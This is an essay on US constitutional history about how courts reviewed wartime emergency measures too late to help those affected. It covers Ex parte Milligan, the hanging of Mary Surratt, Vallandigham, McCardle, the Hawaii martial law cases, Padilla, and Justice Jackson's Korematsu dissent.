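# Courts that rule against emergency measures only after the crisis has passed

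## Ex parte Milligan and three ways a ruling can be late

American governments have responded to wars, attacks and epidemics by jailing people without charge, trying civilians before army officers, forcing Japanese Americans into camps and capping attendance at church. An emergency measure is an action that a government justifies by a declared crisis of this sort. Courts occasionally strike one down when the people it harms sue, but usually not soon. *Judicial Review in Times of Emergency* (Tyler, 2023) reviews the Supreme Court's record from the founding to the Covid-19 pandemic and finds that the justices mostly deferred to presidents and legislatures while an emergency lasted. Rulings against the government often came in the last days of the emergency or after it had ended. The best-known early example is *Ex parte Milligan*, which the Court decided in 1866, about a year after the main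 Confederate army surrendered.

### Milligan's case

Lambdin Milligan was a lawyer in Huntington, Indiana, who had once run for governor. He thought the Southern states had a right to secede, though Indiana fought for the Union. In 1864 army spies reported that a secret society of antiwar Democrats, the Sons of Liberty, planned to free Confederate prisoners from camps across the Midwest and arm them from government arsenals. According to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Civil War Treason Trials*, President Lincoln dismissed the threat until August, when he began to fear he would lose the November election, and then gave his generals authority to act. In early October General Alvin Hovey, who commanded the military district of Indiana, sent troops around the state to arrest Milligan and several others.

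Hovey put them before a military commission, a military court that tries enemy fighters or civilians. *Lincoln and Habeas* (2013) describes it as an old, improvised kind of court, which commanders set up to try violations of the laws of war and to administer justice in territory they occupied. Indiana was not occupied territory, and the commission sat first in a federal courtroom in Indianapolis and later in the chamber of the state supreme court. It set its own procedure and needed only a two-thirds vote for a death sentence, and many of its charges matched no federal crime. On December 10, 1864, the officers convicted Milligan, William Bowles and Stephen Horsey and sentenced them to hang.

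The president had to approve the sentences, and accounts differ on what Lincoln did. According to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis, he confirmed them in January 1865. In *The Law(?) of the Lincoln Assassination*, Lederman (2018) cites a defense lawyer who recalled decades later that Lincoln had been pleased to find errors in the record, because the war might end before they were corrected. Either way, Milligan was still alive when General Lee surrendered on April 9, 1865, and when John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln five days later. The new president, Andrew Johnson, approved the sentences on May 2, and the hanging was set for May 19.

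On May 10 Milligan's lawyers petitioned the federal circuit court in Indianapolis for a writ of habeas corpus, which orders a jailer to bring a prisoner before the court and show that the detention is lawful. In 1863 Congress had allowed the president to suspend the writ, but it required the military to report its prisoners to the courts and the courts to release those whom a grand jury did not indict. A grand jury had met in Indianapolis in January 1865 and had not indicted Milligan.

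David McDonald, the local district judge, and David Davis, a Supreme Court justice who also sat on that circuit, took up the petition. Davis had already told Lincoln privately, about a similar group of prisoners in Illinois, that the army should have left them to the civilian courts. On May 11 he and McDonald wrote to Johnson, urging him to wait. They warned that it would be a "stain on the national character" if the army hanged the men and the Supreme Court then found that the commission had no authority. Johnson commuted the sentences to life at hard labor by the end of May. (Vladeck's *111. Ex parte Milligan and the Limits of Martial Law* puts the commutation before the petition, but the judges would have had little reason to ask for a delay if Johnson had already commuted the sentences.) The two judges then declared themselves divided, which allowed them to send the legal questions to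 the Supreme Court.

The justices heard the case over six days in March 1866. On April 2 Johnson proclaimed the rebellion over in every Confederate state except Texas, and on April 3 the Court ordered the prisoners' release. It published its reasons on December 17.

### What the Court held

All nine justices agreed that Milligan should go free, and the 1863 act was sufficient grounds for his release. No justice accepted the government's argument that the act did not cover prisoners facing military trial.

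Five of the justices also ruled on the constitutional question. Davis wrote for them that the army may not try a civilian in a state loyal to the government "where the courts are open and their process unobstructed." Such a person has a right to a jury and an independent judge, even in wartime. The government's lawyers had argued that the Bill of Rights applied only in peacetime, and Davis replied that this doctrine led directly to anarchy or despotism. He allowed the army to govern only where invasion or civil war has actually closed the courts, in an area of active fighting, and only until they can reopen. The suspension of habeas corpus did not make the commission lawful, since a suspension lets the army hold a prisoner but gives it no power to try him.

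Chief Justice Salmon Chase, joined by three others, concurred in the result but rejected most of Justice David Davis's majority opinion. Chase thought Congress could have authorized the commission under its war powers but had not done so. He believed the quality of the people in office and frequent elections protected against abuse of that power more than doubtful readings of the Constitution did. The justices thus ruled unanimously for Milligan but split five to four on whether Congress could authorize such commissions in the future. Lederman, following the historian Charles Fairman, suggests that the split was really about the defeated South, where many in Congress wanted military courts because local ones would not protect freed slaves. Davis denied having said anything about that. If Fairman is right, the opinions came too late for the war but early in the dispute over military courts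 in the South.

The split matters for precedent, meaning the earlier judgments that later courts are expected to follow. Lawyers distinguish what a court had to decide from what it added. The 1863 act alone would have freed Milligan, so on a strict view the famous constitutional passages were additions. Lederman accepts this technical point but gives it little weight, because both sides had fully argued the constitutional question and five justices plainly meant to condemn the trials.

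Davis wrote that during the rebellion "the temper of the times did not allow that calmness in deliberation" which such a question needs. Now that the public was safe, he wrote, the Court could decide it without passion. This comes close to admitting that the date of the judgment affected its content, so Tyler doubts that *Milligan* counts as a wartime decision at all.

### Three meanings of "late"

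Lawyers and historians call a ruling against an emergency measure late if it comes after the crisis is over, after the measure has ended, or when no court can any longer undo what the measure did. The prisoners of 1865 show why these three kinds of lateness should be kept separate, though people tend to treat them as one.

In the ordinary sense, *Milligan* came after the danger had passed. Lee had surrendered a year before, and the Confederate government no longer existed. The official timeline is less clear. Johnson did not declare the whole war at an end until August 20, 1866, and his attorney general, James Speed, had written that January that a state of war still existed. Officially, then, the Court freed Milligan in wartime. Justice Davis and his contemporaries understood that the danger had passed, but whether a ruling counts as late can depend on who decides when the danger ended.

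Whether the measure had ended is a separate matter, and for Milligan it had not. He was in an Ohio prison, serving a life sentence that the commission's verdict had made possible, and he would have stayed there if the justices had ruled the other way. The ruling also had some effect on the army's practice. On May 1, 1866, four weeks after the judgment, the War Department ordered that civilians should no longer go before military courts where a civil court could try them. (Johnson's proclamation of April 2 had already pointed that way, so the Court cannot take all the credit.)

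The same commission convicted Andrew Humphreys on the same day, but sentenced him to hard labor for the rest of the war, which Hovey reduced to confinement within two Indiana townships. When the Court ruled in April 1866, the fighting had been over for most of a year, so both the danger and his confinement had ended. The ruling established that the officers had lacked the authority to try him, but it came too late to release him.

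A military commission in Washington convicted Mary Surratt, whose son had been close to Booth, of joining the plot to kill Lincoln. Johnson ordered her hanged on July 7, 1865. At two that morning her lawyers woke Andrew Wylie, a judge of the civilian court a few blocks from the theater where Booth shot the president, and asked for habeas corpus, arguing that his court was open and could have tried her. Wylie issued the writ. At half past eleven the general holding her came to court without her. Speed came with him, carrying a note in which Johnson suspended the writ specifically in her case. If the execution went ahead, Speed told the judge, "there is an end of the case." Wylie gave way, saying his court could not overcome the armies of the United States. Less than two hours later the army hanged Surratt and three others.

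Nine months after Mary Surratt was hanged, the Supreme Court accepted in *Milligan* much the same argument that her lawyers had made. She might not have won, because Washington was a garrisoned city and the government could argue that military courts had the power to try offenses against the laws of war, an argument it later dropped in Milligan's case. But Vladeck thinks *Milligan* cast serious, perhaps fatal, doubt on the Washington commission, as did some newspapers and members of Congress at the time.

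Surratt's case also shows that a ruling can come too late for someone while the crisis is still going on. If the Supreme Court had condemned the commissions on July 8, 1865, the ruling would have been prompt by the first test, because the government still claimed to be at war. But it would have been useless to Surratt, who had been hanged the day before. The Court could still free Milligan because Johnson had changed his death sentence to a prison sentence, which a court can end at any time. A court could only try to compensate him for the year he had lost, and when he sued the men responsible, the law limited his damages to five dollars.

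### The stages of a lawsuit

Most people who challenge an emergency measure today sue an official or agency and ask a federal court to order the defendant to stop, rather than petitioning for habeas corpus from jail. The court can issue several kinds of order in such a suit, some faster than others, but only one kind settles whether the measure was lawful.

The fastest form of relief is a temporary restraining order, which is meant only to keep things as they are. A judge can issue one within hours, and without hearing the government if the plaintiff would suffer immediate harm in the meantime. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees.

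A preliminary injunction takes more work and lasts longer, blocking the measure while the case is being decided. Both sides argue first, usually on written evidence. The plaintiff must chiefly show that the claim will probably succeed and that waiting would cause harm that a final judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the government and the public interest, and in an emergency the whole dispute can be about these. A judge who grants the injunction is predicting that the measure will probably be found unlawful, and may decide otherwise once the evidence is in.

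A stay suspends a lower court's ruling, or an official action, while review continues. Plaintiffs may ask for a stay of an agency's order. A government that has lost in the trial court may also ask a higher court for a stay, which, if granted, puts the measure back into force despite the plaintiffs' win there. These requests often reach the Supreme Court on its emergency docket, where, as Tyler describes, the justices act quickly and without full briefing and argument.

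The ruling on the merits, which decides whether the measure was lawful, comes last, after both sides have exchanged documents and, if they dispute the facts, called witnesses. The loser can appeal to a court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case, which it usually declines to do. All this takes months at best and often years. The rules ordinarily give the federal government 60 days to answer a complaint, and give either side 60 days to file an appeal when the government is a party. Surratt was hanged less than twelve weeks after her arrest. If the government withdraws the measure partway through, the court may dismiss the case as moot, meaning that no order would still make a difference to the parties, without reaching the merits.

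Complaints that courts rule late are usually about the merits ruling. Temporary orders matter because they can keep the situation repairable until that ruling arrives. Milligan never had a temporary order. Two judges wrote President Johnson a letter, which had no legal force, and he happened to listen. Two months later, Judge Wylie issued a writ of habeas corpus for Mary Surratt, and Johnson overrode it.

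### What good, and for whom

How much a late ruling helps people depends on what has already happened to them. The ruling freed Milligan but did nothing for Surratt. The government also arrested thousands of other civilians without trial during the war. Jackson (1951), in *Wartime Security and Liberty Under Law*, a lecture he gave while a Supreme Court justice, reported at least 13,000 such detentions and estimates as high as 38,000. Those already released by April 1866 gained, at most, a better argument that someone had wronged them.

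Late rulings can also help people whom a government will want to lock up or try in a later emergency. Cole (2003), in *Judging the Next Emergency*, thinks these people benefit most. His model is *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court established its power to strike down acts of Congress but gave William Marbury nothing. Cole argues that in national security cases the person in court often loses, or wins too late, but the precedent limits what officials can do the next time. If he is right, a judgment that was useless to Surratt could still do a great deal of good. If officials in the next emergency ignore the precedent, or judges find ways around it, then the good that *Milligan* did is mostly limited to freeing three men from a prison in Ohio.

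## What delays a ruling until the crisis is over

Some of the delay would happen even if everyone involved wanted a quick ruling, because a lawsuit has to go through its stages. The measure often stays in force in the meantime. Milligan waited almost eleven months between his lawyers' petition and the order for his release, partly because the Supreme Court did not sit again until December 1865.

The rest of the delay results from people's choices. Judges can decline a case or put off deciding it. Congress can remove it from their jurisdiction, and officials can obstruct the court or end the dispute before it rules. Most long waits include both kinds of delay, and the judges and officials involved rarely admit how much of the wait they chose.

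### No route to the Court

In April 1863 General Ambrose Burnside, who commanded the army in Ohio, announced that he would arrest anyone who made a habit of declaring sympathy for the enemy. Clement Vallandigham, a Democrat who had just left Congress, tested this on May 1 by telling a large crowd that the war was "wicked, cruel, and unnecessary." Soldiers arrested him on May 5, and a military commission began his trial the next day. On May 16 Burnside approved a sentence of imprisonment for the rest of the war. Three days later Lincoln changed the sentence to banishment behind Confederate lines.

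The federal court in Cincinnati had already refused Vallandigham habeas corpus, reasoning that only the commanding general could judge military necessity. He then asked the Supreme Court for a writ of certiorari, which would have made the army send up the record of his trial for review. In *Ex parte Vallandigham*, decided on February 15, 1864, Justice James Wayne wrote that the Court had no power to issue one. The Constitution lets a case start in the Supreme Court only if it involves a state or a foreign diplomat. Any other case has to come up from a lower court under rules that Congress sets, and a military commission was not one of the courts Congress had listed in 1789. Wayne said this was true "whatever may be the force" of Vallandigham's protest that officers had no authority to try him.

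Hyman (1986), in *Vallandigham, Ex Parte 1 Wallace 243 (1864)*, observes that the ruling postponed a clash between the Court and the president until *Milligan*. (Hyman writes that Vallandigham applied after returning from exile, but he was in Canada when the Court ruled and did not come home until June 1864.) The ruling came reasonably quickly, nine months after Vallandigham's trial, but whether the trial was lawful remained unsettled for another two years. The Court answered much the same question in *Milligan* because the two judges in Indianapolis had sent it to the justices.

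Wayne's reading of the 1789 law is respectable, and no justice dissented from the result. But deciding the case on jurisdiction was also very convenient in the middle of a war. The opinion doesn't show which mattered more, so it is unclear whether the law required this delay or the Court chose it.

### Congress takes the case away

In February 1867, Congress widened access to the federal courts with a Habeas Corpus Act that let them free anyone held in violation of the Constitution and allowed appeals to the Supreme Court. The act was meant to help freed slaves whom Southern state courts treated unfairly, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte McCardle* (2020). Within the year, William McCardle, a white Mississippi newspaper editor, was using it to challenge the military governments that Congress had set up across the South.

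McCardle had called the officers in charge "infamous, cowardly, and abandoned villains" and written inflammatory articles about black suffrage. The army arrested him on November 8, 1867, and ordered a trial by military commission. Robert Hill, the federal judge in Mississippi, refused to release him. Hill distinguished *Milligan* because Congress had expressly authorized military rule in Mississippi but not in Indiana. McCardle appealed. In February 1868 the justices unanimously held that they had jurisdiction, and heard argument on the merits from March 2 to 9.

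Republicans in Congress expected to lose the case. Representative Robert Schenck said openly that he had lost confidence in most of the justices and thought it his duty to "clip the wings of that court." House Republicans amended a minor bill on tax appeals to repeal the Supreme Court's power to hear appeals under the 1867 act, including those already pending. President Johnson, then facing an impeachment trial, vetoed the bill on March 25. Congress overrode him on March 27, eighteen days after the argument had ended. The House vote was 115 to 57, and one switched vote would have sustained the veto.

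The justices then put the case off until their next term. Justice Robert Grier protested that the public would think the Court had waited for Congress to relieve it of a duty. On April 12, 1869, Chief Justice Chase announced for a unanimous Court that it could no longer decide the appeal. The Constitution gives the Court its appellate power "with such exceptions" as Congress makes, and Congress had plainly made one. Chase wrote that the Court was "not at liberty to inquire into the motives of the legislature."

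Congress chose this delay, but the justices contributed to it. Justice Harold Burton wrote in 1955 that they would probably have held the decision over anyway, because Chase had to preside at Johnson's trial. Later in 1869, in *Ex parte Yerger*, the justices said that Congress had acted before they had time to consider the earlier case. They also held that they could still hear habeas cases under older laws, so the repeal had removed only one way to bring such a case to the Court. But they again did not decide whether the commissions were lawful. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the Court never ruled definitively on military rule in the South, which ended in 1877 when the last troops withdrew.

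### A general and a judge in Hawaii

Hours after Japanese planes attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the governor of Hawaii suspended habeas corpus, declared martial law and transferred his powers and those of the local judges to the commanding general. Army officers took over criminal trials. The History News Network's *The Tyrannical History of Military Tribunals for Civilians* reports that Honolulu's provost court held 22,480 trials in 1942 and 1943, and that 99 percent ended in conviction.

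The army also held people without trial. Walter Glockner and Erwin Seifert were American citizens born in Germany. According to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Seifert and Glockner cases*, the army held them on anonymous accusations, including one that Glockner had given friends a Hitler salute in 1938, and never charged either man. On June 30, 1943, they petitioned Delbert Metzger, the federal judge in Honolulu, for habeas corpus.

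Metzger ruled on August 16 that a proclamation returning some powers to civilian officials had also restored habeas corpus, and he ordered General Robert Richardson, the military governor, to produce the prisoners. The *Memorandum of Chronology, Hawaiian Habeas Corpus Cases* (1943), a government account from that October, describes what followed. On August 17 a deputy marshal waited by Richardson's car with the court papers, but military police physically kept him away. The Justice Department accepted the papers on the general's behalf four days later, but Richardson still refused to bring the two men to court. On August 25 Metzger found him in contempt and fined him $5,000.

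About fifteen minutes later an officer handed the judge a copy of General Order No. 31. Richardson had forbidden anyone in Hawaii to take part in a habeas corpus proceeding, and he mentioned Metzger specifically. Violators would face a military court. (The memorandum gives the maximum as a year in prison and a $5,000 fine, while the Densho Encyclopedia has five years at hard labor.)

Richardson could hold up the case without winning any legal argument, because Metzger would not issue a final judgment until he saw the prisoners, and nobody could appeal without one. The Justice Department believed that the suspension of habeas corpus was lawful and wanted the Supreme Court to confirm it, but Richardson claimed that judges could not consider the question. He also had practical reasons for staying away from court. In a telegram to Washington, he complained that Metzger wanted to question him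 in person about whether martial law was valid and necessary.

Two officials flew out from Washington to arrange a test case but ended up arranging a bargain. In October the army took Glockner and Seifert to the mainland and freed them. Richardson withdrew his order, Metzger cut the fine to $100, and President Roosevelt pardoned Richardson in January 1944. Habeas corpus remained suspended in Hawaii, and around 1,400 other internees never got a ruling for Glockner and Seifert that they might have used to seek their own release.

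### The government ends the dispute

Once Glockner and Seifert were free, their cases were moot. The Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies," and judges read this to mean that the parties must have something at stake from the first filing to the last appeal. The rule keeps courts from giving legal advice about disputes that have ended. But when the government is the defendant and controls the measure, it can often decide when the dispute ends.

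The U.S. government has made cases moot by returning seized property as well as by releasing prisoners. On November 2, 1918, nine days before the First World War armistice, President Wilson signed an order taking over the country's undersea telegraph cables. The owners sued Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, who ran the cables for the government. They argued that no military need remained. Judge Learned Hand dismissed the suits because he thought only the president could judge the need. The government returned the cables at the start of May 1919, while the appeal was before the Supreme Court, and in June the justices ordered the suits, *Commercial Cable v. Burleson*, dismissed as moot. The companies might well have lost anyway, since the Court upheld the wartime takeover of the telephone lines in another case that month.

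Montgomery Ward, the mail-order and department store company, came closer to a lasting ruling. After it refused to obey the National War Labor Board in a union dispute, Roosevelt ordered the army in December 1944 to seize its stores and warehouses in several cities. A federal judge in Chicago ruled the seizure unlawful in January 1945, but the army stayed in possession while the government appealed. In June an appeals court reversed the ruling by two votes to one. The army returned the properties in October, after Japan's surrender, and by the end of the year the Supreme Court had vacated, or canceled, the judgment and ordered the case dismissed. The Court commonly does this when a case becomes moot on appeal, so that nobody is bound by a ruling they had no chance to overturn. This left no binding answer on whether the president could seize a retailer.

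Judges recognize that defendants could abuse the mootness rule, and they have made two main exceptions to it. One covers voluntary cessation, where the defendant stops doing what the plaintiff complained of. Because the defendant could start again, the court does not dismiss the case unless the defendant clearly shows that the conduct will not recur. In 2024 the Supreme Court applied this test to the FBI and held unanimously that taking a man off the No Fly List had not ended his lawsuit.

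The other exception is for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review." The Court first used that phrase in a 1911 case about railroad regulators whose orders expired before any appeal could finish. Under the modern test, the measure must be too short-lived for courts to review, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable prospect of facing it again.

Emergency measures are usually short-lived enough to meet the first requirement, but it is harder to show that the same plaintiff will face them again. Another president may well seize companies in another war, but probably not the same companies. The cable owners had an especially weak claim because Congress had authorized the takeover only until the peace. Montgomery Ward had a stronger claim because the government had already seized its Chicago operations once, in April 1944, when soldiers carried the chairman, Sewell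 Avery, out of his office. President Truman was also still seizing businesses under the wartime labor law in the month the army returned the stores. The justices disposed of Montgomery Ward's case in a brief order that did not explain why neither exception applied.

A dispute over which court should hear the case delayed a ruling on the detention of Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom federal agents arrested at a Chicago airport in May 2002. The government said he had come home to plan an attack with a radioactive bomb. In June President George W. Bush declared him an enemy combatant, meaning that the military could hold him without charge, and sent him to a Navy jail in South Carolina. Padilla's lawyer petitioned for habeas corpus in New York and won in the appeals court. In June 2004 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the lawyer should have filed in South Carolina, so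 Padilla had to start over after two years in military custody.

In September 2005 an appeals court in Virginia held that the president could detain Padilla. He asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, and the government's reply was due on November 28. On November 22 the government announced that a grand jury in Miami had indicted him on other charges, which did not mention a bomb. It asked the Virginia court to approve his transfer to civilian custody and to withdraw the September opinion. The court refused both requests. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that the timing gave at least an appearance that the government was trying to avoid Supreme Court review.

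The Supreme Court allowed the transfer in January 2006 and declined on April 3 to hear the case. Three justices voted to hear it, one short of the four required. One of them, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, argued that stopping voluntarily did not make the case moot, since the government had not given up the power it claimed and could still send Padilla back to the Navy jail. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for three justices, did not really dispute this. He acknowledged that Padilla had reason to worry about another change of custody, but thought the courts could deal with that if it happened, and a ruling at that point would not affect where Padilla was held. Kennedy did not have to decide whether the case was moot, because the Supreme Court can refuse almost any case.

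These episodes differ in how much the government seems to have intended the result. It gave back the cables and the stores after the fighting stopped, as it would probably have done without a lawsuit. In Hawaii, it released the prisoners as part of an explicit deal to end the court fight. Padilla's transfer lies somewhere between. Prosecutors may have had their own reasons for bringing charges that November, but Luttig, who had seen the government's side of the case more closely than most people, was suspicious.

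### The justices take their time

The courts eventually ruled on martial law in Hawaii in a case that began on February 24, 1944, when Lloyd Duncan, a civilian shipfitter, fought with two Marine sentries at the Honolulu navy yard. By then the bars and movie theaters had reopened, and the civilian courts were holding jury trials again, except in cases under military orders. One of those orders prohibited assaulting a sentry. A military court convicted Duncan on March 2 and sentenced him to six months.

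Duncan petitioned for habeas corpus that spring. This time the army defended itself in court, and General Richardson conceded in his testimony that he needed a military court in Hawaii no more than he would in California or Pennsylvania. Metzger ordered Duncan's release. Another judge ordered the release of Harry White, a stockbroker whom the army had tried for embezzling a civilian's stock. The army had tried White three days after bringing him before the military court, without a jury or time for his lawyer to prepare.

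The trial judges therefore ruled within a few months, while the war was still on, but the appeals took much longer. President Roosevelt ended martial law on October 24, 1944, and about a week later the appeals court reversed both rulings. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the cases in February 1945, heard argument on December 7, and announced its decision on February 25, 1946. By then, nearly two years had passed since Duncan's conviction, and the war had been over for six months.

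In *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for both men. Justice Hugo Black wrote that when Congress allowed the governor of Hawaii to declare "martial law," it did not mean to let the army replace the courts with its own tribunals. The end of martial law had not ended the cases because the sentences still stood. Duncan had been out on bail and still had six months to serve.

By then, though, the government no longer argued that the suspension of habeas corpus barred the petitions, since Roosevelt had restored the writ along with civilian government. The justices therefore did not decide whether the suspension had been valid, the question Metzger and Richardson had fought over in 1943.

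Cole cites Edward Corwin, a leading constitutional scholar of the time, who speculated in 1947 that the justices had deliberately held back their ruling until it was clear that the army would not need martial law in Hawaii again. This is possible, but the dates alone are weak evidence. The Court does not hear arguments over the summer, and a case it accepts in February often waits until autumn, so ordinary scheduling could explain most of the ten months before the argument. However, the justices had seemed to consider timing in an earlier case. They announced *Ex parte Endo*, a ruling for an interned Japanese American woman, one day after the army lifted the order keeping her from the West Coast.

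Better evidence comes from an appeals judge. In *Kahanamoku v. Duncan*, Stephens (1946) reveals that he disagreed with his colleagues in 1944 and wrote a long dissent in Duncan's favor. He withheld it because the war was not yet won and he thought publishing it "held more possibility of harm than of good." He filed it only after the Supreme Court had ruled. For more than a year, readers of the appeals court's decision would have thought all its judges agreed with the army.

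Justice Burton, dissenting with Justice Felix Frankfurter, suggested that his colleagues ask whether they would have ordered these prisoners' release "with the war against Japan in full swing." He thought they would have been wrong to, and that they might have embarrassed themselves by trying to enforce such an order against the army. He meant this as a reason to rule against Duncan in 1946 as well, but it could equally explain why courts wait until a crisis is over.

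Judges can also control the timing without delaying any particular case. Tushnet (2003), in *Defending Korematsu?*, points out that the justices might refuse the most troubling cases during a war, then accept others that raise the same question and rule against the government once it is over. He was responding to a draft by the political scientists Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Gary King, who had counted Supreme Court decisions from 1941 to 1999 and found that people claiming violations of their rights won slightly more often in wartime. A count like this leaves out the cases the justices declined to hear. (In the published version, from 2005, the three found that war made the justices less protective of rights, but only in cases unrelated to the war.)

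### Why judges hesitate

Cole gives four reasons why judges do badly during a crisis. They are part of the government and of a frightened public, so they tend to rally behind the president. They find security claims hard to assess because the government often keeps the evidence secret, so the other side cannot answer it. They worry that the president will defy them, as Lincoln did when he ignored Chief Justice Roger Taney's ruling in *Ex parte Merryman*. Finally, they worry about the consequences if the president obeys.

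Cole suspects that this last fear is the strongest. In 2002 newspapers challenged the government's decision to close the immigration hearings of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. "We could make a decision here... and people could die," Judge Morton Greenberg told the newspapers' lawyer. He had watched the second plane hit the World Trade Center and said he could not erase it from his mind. His court ruled for the government.

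A judge's fear of defiance can come from recent events. Military police had turned away Metzger's marshal, and within minutes of fining a general, Metzger received the general's threat to prosecute him. But the threat did not deter him for long, because he ruled against the army again the next year in Duncan's case. Stephens, who did not publish his dissent, was in no danger but was worried about the war.

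Most of these pressures ease as the danger recedes. By 1946 a judge could side with Duncan without risking a battle or a confrontation with the army, and the public had calmed down. This is probably why the same courts that defer in wartime can seem so confident a few years later. It also gives an unsure judge some reason to wait, even when nobody is obstructing the case.

Unlike the other causes of delay, secrecy does not necessarily end with the war. Cole's example is *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 decision that upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government had hidden from the justices its own doubts about the threat, and courts overturned the convictions about forty years later because of what it had concealed. Waiting helps a judge overcome secrecy only if someone eventually opens the files. In Hawaii the evidence came out in 1944, during the war,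 because Metzger had the officers testify.

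## The view that late rulings come too late to help

Clinton Rossiter, a political scientist at Cornell, studied how the Supreme Court had treated presidents in wartime. In *The Supreme Court and the Commander in Chief* (1951), he argued that judges cannot stop a president who uses the army to suspend civilians' liberties, and can barely soften the president's actions. He wrote that judges may defend liberty eloquently afterward, but the relief will be "precious little and far too late."

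The First World War is good evidence for the view that late rulings come too late to help. According to Cole, federal courts convicted more than a thousand people for speaking against the war or the draft. The Supreme Court reviewed only a handful of the convictions and upheld all of those.

Judge Learned Hand, who had dismissed the cable companies' suits over the First World War seizure of their lines, told new citizens in New York in May 1944 that people who relied on constitutions, laws and courts had "false hopes" (Hand 1944, *The Spirit of Liberty*). He said that liberty lives in people's hearts, and that if they stop caring about it, courts and constitutions can do little to keep it alive.

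Zaremby, in *Learned Hand's Two Concepts of (Judicial) Liberty*, finds that Hand considered independent judges a necessary part of a free society. But in a 1942 address, excerpted in Better Chancery's *The Spirit of Moderation* (2019), Hand argued that in return for this independence, judges should not have the last word on a society's basic conflicts over right and wrong.

Hand's claim is harder to test than Rossiter's, because whenever a court protects someone, Hand's defenders can reply that the public must not have given up on liberty yet. Rossiter's claim is about relief, so one can check what happened to the people who sued.

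Justice Robert Jackson made the most careful argument on this side, in a case about the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

### Hirabayashi and Korematsu

In February 1942 President Roosevelt allowed military commanders to exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. Congress made it a crime to disobey the commanders' orders. General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, first imposed a night curfew. The only citizens it covered were those of Japanese descent. He then ordered everyone of Japanese descent to leave. The army moved more than 110,000 people, most of them American citizens, to guarded "assembly centers" and from there to camps inland.

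Gordon Hirabayashi, a student at the University of Washington, broke the curfew and refused to report for removal. A jury convicted him of both offenses, and the judge imposed concurrent three-month sentences. Because the curfew conviction alone supported the sentence, the Supreme Court could avoid the question of removal. In June 1943, after the army had finished removing people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, the justices unanimously upheld the curfew. According to FindLaw's *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary*, Chief Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that residents with ethnic ties to an invading enemy might be more dangerous than others. He also wrote more than once that the Court was deciding only about the curfew.

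Fred Korematsu, a welder from Oakland, stayed home when the army ordered him to leave. Police arrested him in San Leandro on May 30, 1942, and a federal judge convicted him that September. On December 18, 1944, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Korematsu v. United States*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that restrictions on a single racial group are "immediately suspect" and that courts must examine them very strictly. He then accepted the army's judgment that some Japanese Americans were disloyal and that it could not quickly identify them.

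Black also ruled narrowly. He treated leaving the area, reporting to an assembly center and going on to a camp as three separate duties. Korematsu had been convicted only of failing to leave, so Black declined to rule on the camps. Justice Owen Roberts objected in dissent that the orders were a trap, because the only lawful way for Korematsu to leave was through an assembly center.

Korematsu's lawyers had argued that the danger of invasion had passed by May 1942, and nobody feared one by December 1944, when the Court ruled. Black nevertheless judged the order as of the day DeWitt issued it. He refused to use "the calm perspective of hindsight," although Davis had welcomed hindsight in *Milligan*. Black's refusal counts against the view that judges do better once the danger has receded.

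### Jackson's dissent

Jackson had voted to uphold the curfew in *Hirabayashi*. Barrett (2005), in *A Commander's Power, a Civilian's Reason*, quotes notes from the justices' private conference in October 1944, at which Jackson said he would go no further than that. The last step of his dissent follows only if one accepts the earlier ones.

Jackson began by noting that Korematsu's only crime was remaining in the state where he was born. A German or Italian citizen could have stayed there, and so could a paroled traitor of other ancestry. Korematsu's presence was criminal only because of who his parents were, and Jackson thought it basic to American law that "guilt is personal and not inheritable."

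Jackson accepted that a commander defending a threatened coast has to succeed, and that nobody should expect every order to meet the usual constitutional tests. "The armed services must protect a society, not merely its Constitution," he wrote. But he denied that a sensible military order was therefore constitutional. If it were, every military order would be constitutional and judges would have nothing to decide.

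Jackson thought a court could not even check whether a military order was necessary. No court had taken evidence on DeWitt's reasons, so the justices had only the general's own unsworn account, which no lawyer had cross-examined. Jackson expected this to happen every time. Armies act on secret information and on guesses that nobody can prove, so judges reviewing a military order would end up taking the army's word for it.

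Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), argued that judges do more lasting harm by approving an unconstitutional military order than the army does by issuing it. A military order rarely outlives the emergency, and the next commander can revoke it, but a Supreme Court opinion approving the order becomes part of the Constitution as later judges understand it. The principle "then lies about like a loaded weapon," ready for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need. Jackson already had an example in the Court's 1943 decision upholding a curfew. The Court had insisted then that it was approving nothing else, but eighteen months later the *Korematsu* majority cited that decision as its reason for approving the expulsion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

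This is why Jackson would not enforce the order. Prosecutors wanted civilian judges to punish Korematsu for disobeying a general. Jackson wrote that judges may apply only law, and that they become "instruments of military policy" if they enforce an unconstitutional command. He would have reversed the conviction and freed Korematsu.

Jackson would not have tried to stop the army, though, if soldiers had removed Korematsu by force without asking a court for help. He thought judges could not tell whether the removal was necessary, and could not make an army obey them if they ruled that it was not. He did not want the public to rely on the Court for a review that seemed to him "wholly delusive." He thought the main restraint on people who command armies had to come from voters and from the judgment of history.

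Barrett traces this pessimism partly to Jackson's years in Roosevelt's administration. In 1935, when the Court seemed likely to rule against the president's decision to leave the gold standard, Roosevelt prepared to announce that he would defy the ruling. Jackson was in on the preparations. The Court ruled in a way that Roosevelt could accept, so he never made the announcement.

### Objections to Jackson

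Justice Felix Frankfurter answered Jackson in the same case. He argued that the Constitution gives the government power to wage war, so an order that is a reasonable way of waging war is constitutional. Calling such an order reasonable but unconstitutional, he wrote, made the Constitution a tool for "dialectic subtleties." Jackson could reply that he had said only that he couldn't tell whether the order was reasonable.

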